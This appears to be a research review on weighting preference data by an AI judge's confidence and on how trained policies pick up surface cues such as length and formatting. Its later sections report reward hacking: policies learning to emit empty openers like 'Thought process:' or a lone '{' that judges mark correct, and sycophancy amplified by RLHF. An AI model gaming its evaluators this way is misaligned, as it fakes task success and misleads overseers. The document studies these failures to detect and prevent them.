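Weighting can both improve the labels and strengthen the cue. If q and s are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, weighting cuts wrong labels from about 15% to 6% and raises the share of winners with more of the cue from about 65% to 71%. A developer who checked only accuracy would see the improvement but miss the stronger cue.

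Confidence filtering is more erratic. With equal gaps, a cutoff of 0.8 keeps only pairs in which the winner has the cue. With mixed gaps, the same cutoff keeps the first two rows of the table, which removes every wrong label and lowers the cue's share to 50%. Raising the cutoff to 0.85 leaves only the first row, where every winner has the cue.

A real judge's confidence can reflect how clear-cut a pair is. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports 300 comparisons in which its authors agreed with each other 55% of the time on pairs where the judge was least confident and 82% of the time where it was most confident. This resembles the mixed-gap example, in which clear-cut pairs get higher weights, but it doesn't show whether surface cues also raised the judge's confidence.

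A larger share for the cue also doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn it. Every label in the equal-gap example is correct, so a policy that could recognize quality perfectly wouldn't need the cue. The 72% matters if a cue such as bullet points is easier to learn than sound reasoning.

### Published theory on biased judges and weighted labels

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of the margin model, in which the judge's log-odds equal the human reward difference plus a bias term. The paper examines which pairs a developer should send to the judge and shows that this choice can expose a bias that had previously canceled out.

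Let δ be the judge's probability of preferring A minus the human probability, and let X be the difference between the answers in some feature, such as length. The average of δX measures how far the judge's errors would pull a reward model toward that feature. If the developer multiplies the influence of each pair by a factor ω, which averages 1, then

$$E_{\text{new}}[\delta X] = E_{\text{old}}[\delta X] + E_{\text{old}}[(\omega - 1)\,\delta X]$$

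Suppose a judge overrates longer answers by 10 percentage points on coding questions and underrates them by 10 points on medical questions. The errors cancel in an even mix of the two. If coding questions get 80% of the weight, the judge favors longer answers by 6 points on average. Du and colleagues apply the formula to choosing pairs, but it holds for any reweighting, so weighting by confidence could cause the same shift if the judge is more confident about code. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because a calibrated judge can still be biased on longer answers.

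Their remedy, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, favors pairs that make it possible to tell quality and bias apart. With one measure of quality and one cue, the usable information about quality is

$$I = A - \frac{C^2}{D}$$

where A is the apparent information about quality, D is the information about the bias, and C is the overlap between them. If the better answer always has the cue, the judge's verdicts can't reveal which of the two it is responding to, and I is zero. Confidence weighting moves the data in that direction. Quality and the cue are uncorrelated before weighting in both worked examples, but afterward their correlation is 0.44 with equal gaps and 0.14 with mixed gaps.

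Du and colleagues tested their design on about 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 judges, using the judges' probabilities as labels. They compared it with a similar design that ignored bias when choosing pairs. Their design had 29.1% lower regret, which measures how far the policy implied by the learned reward falls short of one based on a model of human preferences. It predicted people's choices only slightly better, with 58.27% accuracy against 58.21%. They didn't test whether any particular cue made the judges more confident.

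The theory assumes that rewards and biases are both linear in known features, and that the developer has some trusted human labels. The developer must learn the bias features from past comparisons that both people and the judge have labeled. In a simulation with few such comparisons, the design did worse than the one that ignored bias. It did about as well when there were about as many past comparisons as new judge labels, and better when there were twice as many.

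*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) weights each pair by how strongly the policy disagrees with its label, not by the judge's confidence. A pair keeps its full weight if the policy agrees with the label or disagrees only mildly. Stronger disagreement lowers the weight and can eventually reverse the label.

They also prove a limit on what any method can learn from one label per pair. Suppose a label is as likely to be flipped as not, and the true margin d is known. Even the best test for a flip is then wrong with probability

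$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

This is 38% for a margin of 0.5 and 5% for a margin of 3. Finding every flipped label among n pairs requires margins of about ln n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 pairs.

Their guarantee for the method itself assumes that the margin is linear in the features, that the true margins grow with the dataset, and that the initial fit points in the right direction. A consistently biased judge could make the last assumption false. In the mixed-gap example, the right and wrong labels both follow the rule q + 0.5s. A policy that learned this rule would agree with every label, so the method would leave all the wrong ones at full weight.

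### Weighting a fixed dataset or the policy's own answers

The theory so far applies to a fixed set of pairs. In training, a cue's effect also depends on whether the policy can influence the answers being judged.

If the developer weights a fixed dataset, the answers exist before training begins. The policy may learn a cue that the weighted labels favor, but it can't add pairs that make the judge more confident. The developer can also measure the cue's share of the total weight in advance.

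Weighting the policy's own answers creates a feedback loop. In each round, the policy writes new pairs, the judge labels them, and the judge's confidence sets their weights. A cue that the policy learns in one round will appear more often in the next. The loss doesn't directly reward the policy for confident verdicts, only for making preferred answers more likely than rejected ones.

For a cue that is either present or absent, this loop slows down by itself as the cue becomes more common. When half of the policy's answers have the cue, two random answers differ on it 50% of the time. When 90% have it, they differ only 18% of the time, so fewer comparisons can reward it. Length has no such limit, because one answer can always be longer than the other.

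Older theory on classifiers shows that this kind of loop can weaken or strengthen a cue. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier that trains on its own predictions. Training minimizes the average of e^(−|t|), where t is the classifier's margin, so it favors large margins. They proved that this removes a spurious feature, meaning one unrelated to the correct label, if the classifier starts out fairly accurate and relies only slightly on that feature. The proof also assumes that the spurious feature is normally distributed and that the real signal forms well-separated clusters.

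A small calculation suggests why the starting point matters. If the real signal gives a margin of 2, the loss is 0.135. Letting a random cue add or subtract 0.5 raises the average loss to 0.153, so training reduces the cue's influence. If the real signal gives a margin of 0, the same cue lowers the loss from 1 to 0.607, and training increases its influence.

Chen and colleagues also describe an accurate classifier that comes to rely more on the cue. It is already certain about most examples, so they have almost no effect on training, and the few uncertain ones determine what it learns. This resembles confidence weighting only loosely, because their loss gives uncertain examples more influence and confidence weighting gives them less.

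Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyze a loop in which a language model rewards its own answers according to their log-probability. They prove that the effect of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially over the rounds. The proof assumes that the model always keeps some minimum confidence in its most likely answer and a clear gap between that answer and the next. Success here means that the model concentrates its probability on its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is good. If that answer has a surface cue, the loop can succeed in this sense while making the cue more common.

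### Confidence as the reward

When the judge's confidence is part of the reward, training directly encourages the policy to write answers that make the judge confident. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 and based the reward on the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the judge gives a score of 8 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 5 a probability of 0.4. The expected score is 6.8. If a change in wording raises the probability of an 8 to 0.9, the expected score rises to 7.7. The policy benefits only from confidence in high scores. If the judge starts with a probability of 0.6 for a 5 and 0.4 for an 8, and the change raises the probability of a 5 to 0.9, the expected score falls from 6.2 to 5.3.

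A reward for confidence can still be useful, because fixing a real mistake should also make a judge more confident in a score of 8. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, people preferred summaries from a policy trained on expected scores 74% of the time when comparing them with summaries from the model before reinforcement learning.

Sampling a single score from the judge wouldn't remove the incentive, since the average over many samples is the expected score. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about rewards based on the probability of a reference answer. Using only the judge's most likely score would remove the incentive in this example, but would also produce more ties.

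Developers use probabilities partly to avoid ties. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model to judge whether an answer meets each of several criteria, then builds the reward from the probabilities of those verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities from a linear probe. The policy trained with the probe scored 0.643, compared with 0.594 for one trained on a larger judge's yes-or-no verdicts, but the judges also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using probabilities.

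When every answer passes, the judge's confidence can become the whole training signal. Suppose a judge gives four answers probabilities of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 of meeting a criterion. Under GRPO, pass-or-fail verdicts would give all four an advantage of zero. Using the probabilities as rewards would give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, even if the extra 0.01 came from a surface cue. SERPO's rewards are more complicated because it combines and rescales several criteria.

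Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how the policy's starting behavior affects the outcome. They study agreement with users' false beliefs, but their mathematics applies to any trait. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(kr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the reward and k is how hard training pushes. If g is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the others, the trait's share changes by

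$$\frac{\text{Cov}(g, e^{kr})}{E[e^{kr}]}$$

This has the same form as the effect of confidence weights, but with e^(kr) in place of w and the covariance taken over the policy's own answers.

Suppose a cue adds 0.9 to the expected score, as in the example above, and the answers are otherwise equal. With k = 1, a cue that starts in 10% of answers ends up in 21%, and one that starts in 50% ends up in 71%. With k = 3, the figures are 62% and 94%. In this model, a cue that the starting policy never uses stays at 0%, and one that it always uses stays at 100%.

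When training is strong, the average reward can wrongly predict whether a cue becomes more common. Suppose answers without the cue always earn 0, while answers with it earn −0.5 nine times in ten and 3 otherwise. Answers with the cue average −0.15, and weak training makes the cue rarer. With stronger training (k = 1), the occasional high rewards outweigh the frequent small losses, and the cue becomes more common.

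Shapira and colleagues also tested the predicted direction with reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a false belief, answers that agreed with the user earned a higher average reward than answers that corrected the mistake. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. These tests didn't measure a judge's confidence. The theory assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a related analysis of biased human ratings, notes that the size of the effect in real training systems is still unknown.

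In an experiment with a different kind of confidence, a policy learned to earn the reward with worse answers. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), answers that passed an automatic check earned a bonus for being likely under a reference model. The typical token probability rose from about 0.22 to 0.51, while answer quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The answers became repetitive, and their average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. The bonus measured how predictable the text was, so this isn't evidence about a judge's confidence in its verdicts.

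### Which cues a policy can control

A policy can change any cue that depends on its text, including length, formatting and tone, but some cues are easier to produce than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, told the small model Qwen3-4B to use particular patterns. It succeeded 100% of the time with specific words, 98.67% with blessing phrases, 95% with self-praise and 66% with a strict output format. A policy that can follow such an instruction won't necessarily discover the pattern without one.

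The policy can also partly control how similar its writing is to the judge's. If the judge gives higher rewards to familiar phrasing, training makes that phrasing more common, even if the policy has no access to the judge's own answers. The policy can't change an authorship label that the developer puts in the judge's prompt, but it could write a false claim of authorship into its answer.

Position differs from a cue in the text because the policy can't learn to come first if the developer randomizes the order. This holds even if s stands for first place in the equal-gap example, where pairs won by the first answer would have 72% of the total weight. Lee and colleagues reduced position errors in their pairwise labels by judging each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities.

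A fixed position can also be harmless under GRPO. If the judge compares each of the policy's answers with the same reference answer and always shows the policy's answer second, any constant bonus for being shown second disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves the related result that a judge score shared by every answer in a group doesn't change their ranking. A length bonus doesn't cancel this way, because the answers in a group can differ in length.

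## Training experiments that weight or filter data by judge confidence

In theory, confidence weighting can strengthen or weaken the effect of a surface cue, depending on which verdicts the judge is confident in. Several research groups have trained policies on data weighted or filtered by confidence or a related measure, such as the score margin. Most tested only whether the policy improved. A few also reported how long its answers became, but none reported formatting or hedging in their main results.

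### Confidence weights from a small reward model

The most direct test is *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, which introduces confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO). The researchers train a small reward model on 30% of a set of answer pairs with recorded preferences. The small model then labels the other 70% without access to their recorded preferences. A larger policy trains on those labels with DPO, with each pair's loss weighted by 2σ(|m|) − 1, as in the worked examples above, where m is the small model's margin.

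The small models were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 125 million and 500 million parameters. In the main experiments, they labeled data for policies of 1.3 to 14 billion parameters from the same two families. One dataset was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgments about how helpful and harmless chatbot replies are. The others were TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries, and UltraFeedback. The paper calls all the recorded preferences human labels, although UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4 scores.

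The idea came from a filtering experiment on HH-RLHF, in which the researchers trained only on the pairs with the largest margins. They measured how often a separate reward model gave each policy's answers higher scores than those of the same model before DPO. The table averages the results across the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data and the two combined.

| Training pairs | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
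|---|---|---|
| Most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Most confident 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| All pairs, small model's labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| All pairs, human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |

Weighting did better than filtering. The main experiment included 18 comparisons across three datasets, two model families and three training methods (DPO and two variants). Policies trained with confidence weights averaged 69.1%, compared with 65.8% for policies trained on the recorded preferences. The paper reports this 3.3-point gain as a 5% improvement, which is a relative figure. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gain was about 4 points.

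These comparisons change the labels as well as the weights. The paper's main unweighted baseline, a 2025 method by Tao and Li, averaged 65.7%, but it trains the small model differently. The labels from its small models matched human choices on about 55% of pairs, compared with 65% for CW-PO, so better labels could explain some or all of the difference in averages.

The fourth row of the table is a closer match because those runs use the small model's labels without weights. On the same datasets, the weighted runs averaged 71.8% for OPT-1.3B and 72.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, apparent gains of 5 and 12 points. But the two experiments had different baselines. On the combined data, the human-label policies scored 64.4% (OPT) and 61.8% (Qwen) in the filtering experiment, and 71.5% and 71.1% in the weighting experiment. Compared with the human-label run in the same experiment, unweighted training gained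 1.5 points with OPT and 1.4 with Qwen, while weighted training lost 1.6 points with OPT and gained 4.1 with Qwen.

A comparison of weighting formulas gives cleaner evidence. One alternative weight, σ(|m|), runs only from 0.5 to 1, so it treats the pairs more equally. It averaged 69.4% with the Qwen models, compared with 72.7% for weights that run from 0 to 1. This suggests that the weights do help, at least by this measure. But every figure comes from a single training run. The paper's standard deviations are across three parts of the test set, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

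### The scorer may share the cues

In CW-PO, one reward model labels and weights the pairs, and another scores the trained policy. If both favor the same surface cue, a policy that learns the cue will appear to have improved. The small models disagreed with people on about a third of the pairs, yet policies trained on their labels usually beat policies trained on the human labels. Two explanations fit this result. A model trained on many noisy human judgments may average out the noise. The policy may also learn from the small model's labels whatever reward models tend to have in common, including their biases.

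The two scorers may also have different biases. The HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback experiments used a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, and the TL;DR experiment used an older DeBERTa-based model. In the arithmetic test by Fein and colleagues, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model penalized verbose answers and an older DeBERTa model rewarded them. GPT-4 is a useful second check, but it may respond to some of the same cues.

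The paper and its appendices give no statistics on length or formatting, either for the heavily weighted pairs or for the trained policies' answers. The only evidence is a few printed examples, and it is mixed. In one, the weighted policy's summary of a 60-word Reddit post is about as long as the post. In another, its advice on keeping a nature journal is much shorter than the earlier model's reply. The paper also prints four pairs on which the small model was more than 90% confident and disagreed with people. The small model preferred the shorter answer in three of them, but four selected examples can't establish a pattern.

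One appendix tests what happens when the small model learns a bias, though the bias concerns content, not style. The researchers added harmful answers, falsely marked as preferred, to the small model's training data. As the share of these examples rose from 5% to 20%, the weighted policy's score on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3% to 65.1%. With Tao and Li's unweighted method, it fell further, from 70.1% to 62.2%. The bias therefore reached the policy with both methods. Weighting may have limited the damage, but the two methods also train the small model differently, which could also explain the smaller drop.

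Another appendix reports results for the method on answers that the policy writes during training. A Qwen2.5-3B policy trained this way scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF and 46.2% on TL;DR with confidence weights, and 56.3% and 44.1% without them. With an ordinary reward model as the judge and no weights, it scored 85.3% and 66.9%. The first two TL;DR scores are below 50%, which means the scorer usually preferred the policy's answers from before this training.

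The researchers attribute the failure to a mismatch between the policy's new answers and the older pairs the small model had learned from. If the small model had been unsure of the verdicts it got wrong, the weights should have limited the harm. They made little difference, so its confidence probably didn't predict its errors well on the new answers. The policy may also have learned to exploit a cue, but the researchers didn't check the policy's answers for one.

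### Weights from the policy's own disagreement

Luo and colleagues tested their reliability-weighted DPO in simulations. In some, the label errors depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference, as they would if a judge favored a surface cue.

With these errors, the method reduced the relative error in the learned preferences from 0.666 under ordinary DPO to 0.526. Most of the improvement was in the strength of the preferences, not in which features they favored. The angle between the learned and true directions in feature space fell only from 0.591 to 0.566, compared with 0.153 when the labels were correct. By that measure, the method removed only about 6% of the extra error caused by the bad labels.

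Luo and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs after randomly flipping some of the labels. They ran each setting with three random seeds and used a reward model to pick the winner between each policy and one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels.

| Labels flipped | Win rate, ordinary DPO | Win rate, reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|
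| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

This is strong evidence that the method resists random errors, but those errors don't favor any cue, so the experiment can't show whether the method would resist a biased judge. Shared cues are also a possible problem again with the scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. It scored the new policies higher, but their accuracy on the original labels fell slightly, so the higher scores don't mean that they had learned the recorded preferences better.

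### Weighting the policy's own answers

Weights might matter more when one model writes the questions, answers them and judges the answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, built such a system, called COSE. The model proposes a question, checks whether it is valid, answers it and then grades the answer. The grade is the reward, and confidence determines how strongly the model learns from it. For an answer a to a question q, the weight is

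$$w(q,a) = v(q)\,c_V(q)\,c_J(q,a)$$

where v is the model's rating of the question, c_V is its confidence in that rating, and c_J is its confidence in the grade. All three run from 0 to 1. COSE raises any weight below 0.1 to 0.1, so every answer has some influence.

Wei and colleagues compared training with and without these weights. The results are average scores on benchmarks.

| Model | Tasks | With weights | Without weights |
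|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | General reasoning | 85.4 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mathematics | 79.6 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Code | 48.3 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | General reasoning | 86.3 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 81.4 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Code | 54.5 | 50.4 |

This test has an advantage over CW-PO's because the benchmarks have known answers, so a policy can't score well just by producing outputs that another reward model rates highly. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because the weight also includes the rating v. Training with v alone as the weight would separate the effect of confidence from that of the rating.

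COSE's formula also makes confidence less informative than it sounds. For each token of the judge's output, confidence is

$$c_t = 1 - \frac{H_t}{\log N}$$

where H_t is the entropy of the probabilities for the next token and N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. COSE then averages this over the whole output. Suppose N is 150,000 and the judge is split evenly between "correct" and "incorrect". The entropy is log 2, so c_t is 0.94, even though the verdict is a coin toss. Averaging over the rest of the output can hide the uncertainty further. The paper illustrates the method with a judge confidence of 0.31. With that vocabulary, the judge would have to be as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing each token from about 3,700 equally likely ones, which is hard to reconcile with fluent text.

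The size of the overall gains is another reason for caution. COSE raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 18% to 71.6%. It is hard to see how a model could learn so many facts from its own questions and grades. Until someone replicates these results, the comparison with unweighted training is also weak evidence.

Wei and colleagues warn that confident but wrong feedback can reinforce errors over repeated rounds. COSE would be a good place to look for this effect because the judge always grades its own writing, but its main results don't include answer length or any other surface cue.

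### How large margins can bring length into the data

An older experiment traced a cue from the selected pairs to the trained policy. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a DPO-trained policy as its own judge, with the quantity βh(y) from the DPO loss as the reward. In their method, DICE, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest rewards form a training pair. This selects the pair with the largest margin out of 120 possible pairs, though DICE doesn't weight pairs by confidence.

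In the first round, the preferred answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. In UltraFeedback, which the starting policy had learned from, preferred and rejected answers had nearly the same average length. Most of the length difference therefore came from the policy's implicit reward, not the original labels.

Choosing the best and worst of 16 answers may have roughly tripled the length difference within pairs. If reward and length are normally distributed and correlated, the expected length difference is proportional to the reward difference, which averages 1.13 standard deviations for two random answers and 3.53 for the best and worst of 16. The difference of 1,031 characters would then correspond to about 330 for random pairs. Chen and colleagues did not train on random pairs, so this remains a prediction.

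To test what happens when the length difference disappears, they subtracted a penalty for each character from the reward, choosing the penalty that brought the average difference close to zero (−21 characters). They then trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the new pairs, either alone or in an equal mix with old UltraFeedback pairs.

They evaluated the policies with AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which estimates by regression what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

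| Training pairs | Penalty per character | Average answer length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New only | 0 | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| New only | 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| New only | 0.046 | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Half new, half old | 0 | 2,600 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| Half new, half old | 0.023 | 1,848 | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| Half new, half old | 0.046 | 1,185 | 10.8% | 14.9% |

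Before this training, the policy had a raw win rate of 10.7% and a length-controlled rate of 12.7%. Training on the new pairs without a penalty raised the raw rate by almost 5 points but the length-controlled rate by less than 1, so most of the apparent improvement came with greater length. The penalty of 0.023 shortened the answers and raised the length-controlled rate, while doubling it made the answers much shorter and worse.

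This is good evidence that a policy can learn a cue from the selected pairs, because the policy's answers changed when the researchers changed which pairs they selected. But the evidence is about the judge's verdicts, not its confidence. The researchers didn't compare large-margin pairs with small-margin pairs, so the result can't establish that selecting verdicts the judge was more confident in made the length problem worse.

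### When higher thresholds went with shorter answers

More recently, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) did vary the margin, in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, and found shorter answers when the minimum margin was larger. They reimplemented direct Nash optimization, which in practice repeats DPO on new answers in several rounds. In each round, the policy writes five answers to every prompt, and GPT-4o rates these and one answer of its own from 0 to 6. The researchers keep pairs in which one answer has a high rating and the other is rated lower by at least a set margin, which amounts to filtering by confidence if the margin measures confidence.

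They trained Llama 3.1 8B with five different thresholds. The experiments date from 2024.

| Minimum margin | Selected pairs | Average answer length in characters | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 2,978 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 2,931 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2,619 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 2,551 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 2,542 | 38.1% |

The original model's answers averaged 2,237 characters. Every policy wrote longer answers than that, but the increase was smaller at higher thresholds. If GPT-4o's most confident verdicts mainly favored length, the increase would have been larger at higher thresholds.

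However, the amount of training is a serious confound. At the study's batch size of 32, one pass through 148,764 pairs takes more than 4,600 updates, while one pass through 1,815 pairs takes fewer than 60. If each update makes the answers slightly longer, the policy with the fewest updates will change least, regardless of any effect of the margin.

The share of pairs in which GPT-4o's own answer was preferred also rose, from about 30% at the two lowest thresholds to between 35% and 38% at the others. GPT-4o usually wrote shorter answers than the policy, so this shift could also have held down the length. Tsai and colleagues mention this explanation but note that this share doesn't follow length at every step.

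Variation between runs could have produced the pattern by itself. The longest and shortest averages in the table differ by only 436 characters, and each comes from one of five single runs. The study also trained the same model twice more with a standard threshold of 2, and those policies averaged 3,786 and 5,324 characters, a difference of 1,538, though the three experiments used somewhat different training setups.

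Answers grew longer despite the filtering. In the study's main experiments, which also used a standard threshold of 2, Llama's average length rose from 2,237 to 3,786 characters over three rounds, and Mistral 7B's rose from 1,375 to 7,506. Length-controlled win rates also rose, so the longer answers may have been better. But GPT-4o was both the rater during training and the judge afterward, and the researchers question whether the length adjustment works for answers this long. They did not run the procedure without a filter, so it is unknown whether filtering increased or reduced the growth.

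### Larger margins help, up to a point

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, compared pairs with different margins in more detail. Four models wrote 200 answers to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. For each prompt, the researchers picked the answers with the highest and lowest scores, along with those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven answers form 21 types of pair. The researchers trained each model separately on each type, which produced 84 policies.

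Policies trained on pairs with small score margins did poorly. When the preferred answer scored two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer scored one above, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 34.6%. When the rejected answer instead scored two standard deviations below the mean, the win rate was 48.2%. But pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, which gives the largest possible margin, produced a win rate about 3 points lower than 48.2%.

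The choice of rejected answer caused most of this drop. Using the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one worked well when the rejected answer was about two standard deviations below the mean. If cues in the top-scoring answers were the main problem, choosing those answers should have hurt performance more. Perhaps the lowest-scoring answers were so obviously bad that the policy learned little by avoiding them. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers also gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting.

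The win rate adjusts for length, so large margins can be useful for other reasons. This is only weak evidence against amplification. The adjustment estimates how the judge would have responded to answers of equal length, not whether the policy's answers grew longer, and it doesn't correct for headings, lists or tone.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains policies with and without confidence weights on the same pairs and then compares the surface cues in their answers. The CW-PO and COSE studies test weighting but don't report cues. DICE and the Nash study report length but don't isolate the effect of confidence. It is therefore unknown whether the amplification in the worked examples happens in real training.

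A fairly simple experiment could test this. One AI judge would label a fixed set of pairs in both orders and record its confidence in each verdict. The researchers would then train copies of the same policy in five ways, using the same labels each time.

| Training run | Pairs | Weights | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | All | Equal | Baseline |
| Confidence-weighted | All | Judge's confidence | Effect of weighting |
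| Shuffled weights | All | Same weights, randomly reassigned | Effect of unequal weights alone |
| Confidence-filtered | Most confident 30% | Equal | Effect of filtering |
| Random subset | Random 30% | Equal | Effect of using less data |

The shuffled run is necessary because unequal weights reduce the effective amount of data. A common estimate of the effective number of pairs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

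In the earlier example with mixed quality gaps, this is 77% of the actual number. A policy trained with those weights might differ from the baseline just because a smaller share of the data dominates its training. All five runs should have the same number of updates and the same average weight to avoid the confound in the Nash study. Each would also need several random seeds, given how much answer length varied in that study.

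Before training, the researchers would measure how much of the total weight goes to pairs in which the preferred answer is longer, has more lists or contains fewer hedges. After training, they would measure the same features in each policy's answers to new prompts. They would also need a reliable measure of answer quality that doesn't depend on the same cues as the judge, such as tasks with verifiable answers or blind human ratings of answers matched for length.

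If the confidence-weighted policy wrote longer answers than both the unweighted and shuffled policies, and the gold check showed no improvement, weighting by the judge's confidence would have amplified length. If the answers were both longer and better, some of the added length might be useful. The researchers could then repeat the experiment over several rounds, using pairs each policy writes itself, since a cue that is barely visible after one round could grow in later ones.

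## Reinforcement learning experiments: which judge flaws policies exploit

Reinforcement learning gives a policy many chances to find a judge's flaws, because the policy keeps writing new answers for the judge to score. If an answer earns a high score for a bad reason, training makes similar answers more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises but the policy gets no better at the task.

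A policy can fail to exploit even a serious flaw in its judge. The experiments below suggest that whether it exploits a flaw depends on how often it happens to produce answers that the judge misjudges, and on how much reward those answers earn compared with its other answers. These studies measure verdicts or scores, and none reports the judge's confidence.

### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an extreme case while training a policy on reasoning problems. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given each question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and had to say yes or no on whether the two answers matched. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" and "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

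The researchers then gave ten empty answers of this kind, such as a blank space or a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them.

| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one string on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
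| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Qwen2.5 judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters accepted few empty answers and judged real ones well, but the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more empty answers. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of accepting empty answers on grade-school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. The judge may have been solving the problem itself and then approving its own solution, but the experiment can't confirm this. On general reasoning, the same change cut the rate from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set of questions but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on another.

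Training the judge differently can fix much of the problem. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, which usually announce a plan without carrying it out, and labeled them as wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. It accepted the ten test strings only 0.1% of the time on average, although none of them was in the added data, and it still agreed closely with people about real answers.

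These judges are now old, but newer models can have the same flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 84.7% of math problems. The model accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2%, so a developer who tested just that string would have thought the judge fairly safe.

### When a more accurate judge is easier to exploit

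A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can be a poor guide to how reliable it will be in training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on math problems. A rule-based program checked each answer first. It almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected many correct ones written in an unexpected form, so an AI judge rechecked every rejected answer.

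With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the judge, the policy's average score on math benchmarks reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 with the rules alone. Further training made this judge more accurate. Among answers the rules had rejected, 73% of those it accepted were correct, up from 68%, and it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%. Yet the policy learned to exploit the improved judge, which it hadn't done with the original, and its best score was only 55.6.

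Huang and colleagues checked the judges' rewards during training against outside verdicts from GPT-4o. They also tested the judges on deliberately odd answers, such as empty characters and garbled text. Every judge that wrote out its reasoning was easy to fool, while judges that output only a verdict were much harder to fool. A policy trained with a verdict-only judge showed no reward hacking.

Ordinary test sets miss this weakness because they contain few empty or garbled answers. If a judge gets better at scoring normal answers but worse at scoring strange ones, its measured accuracy will still go up.

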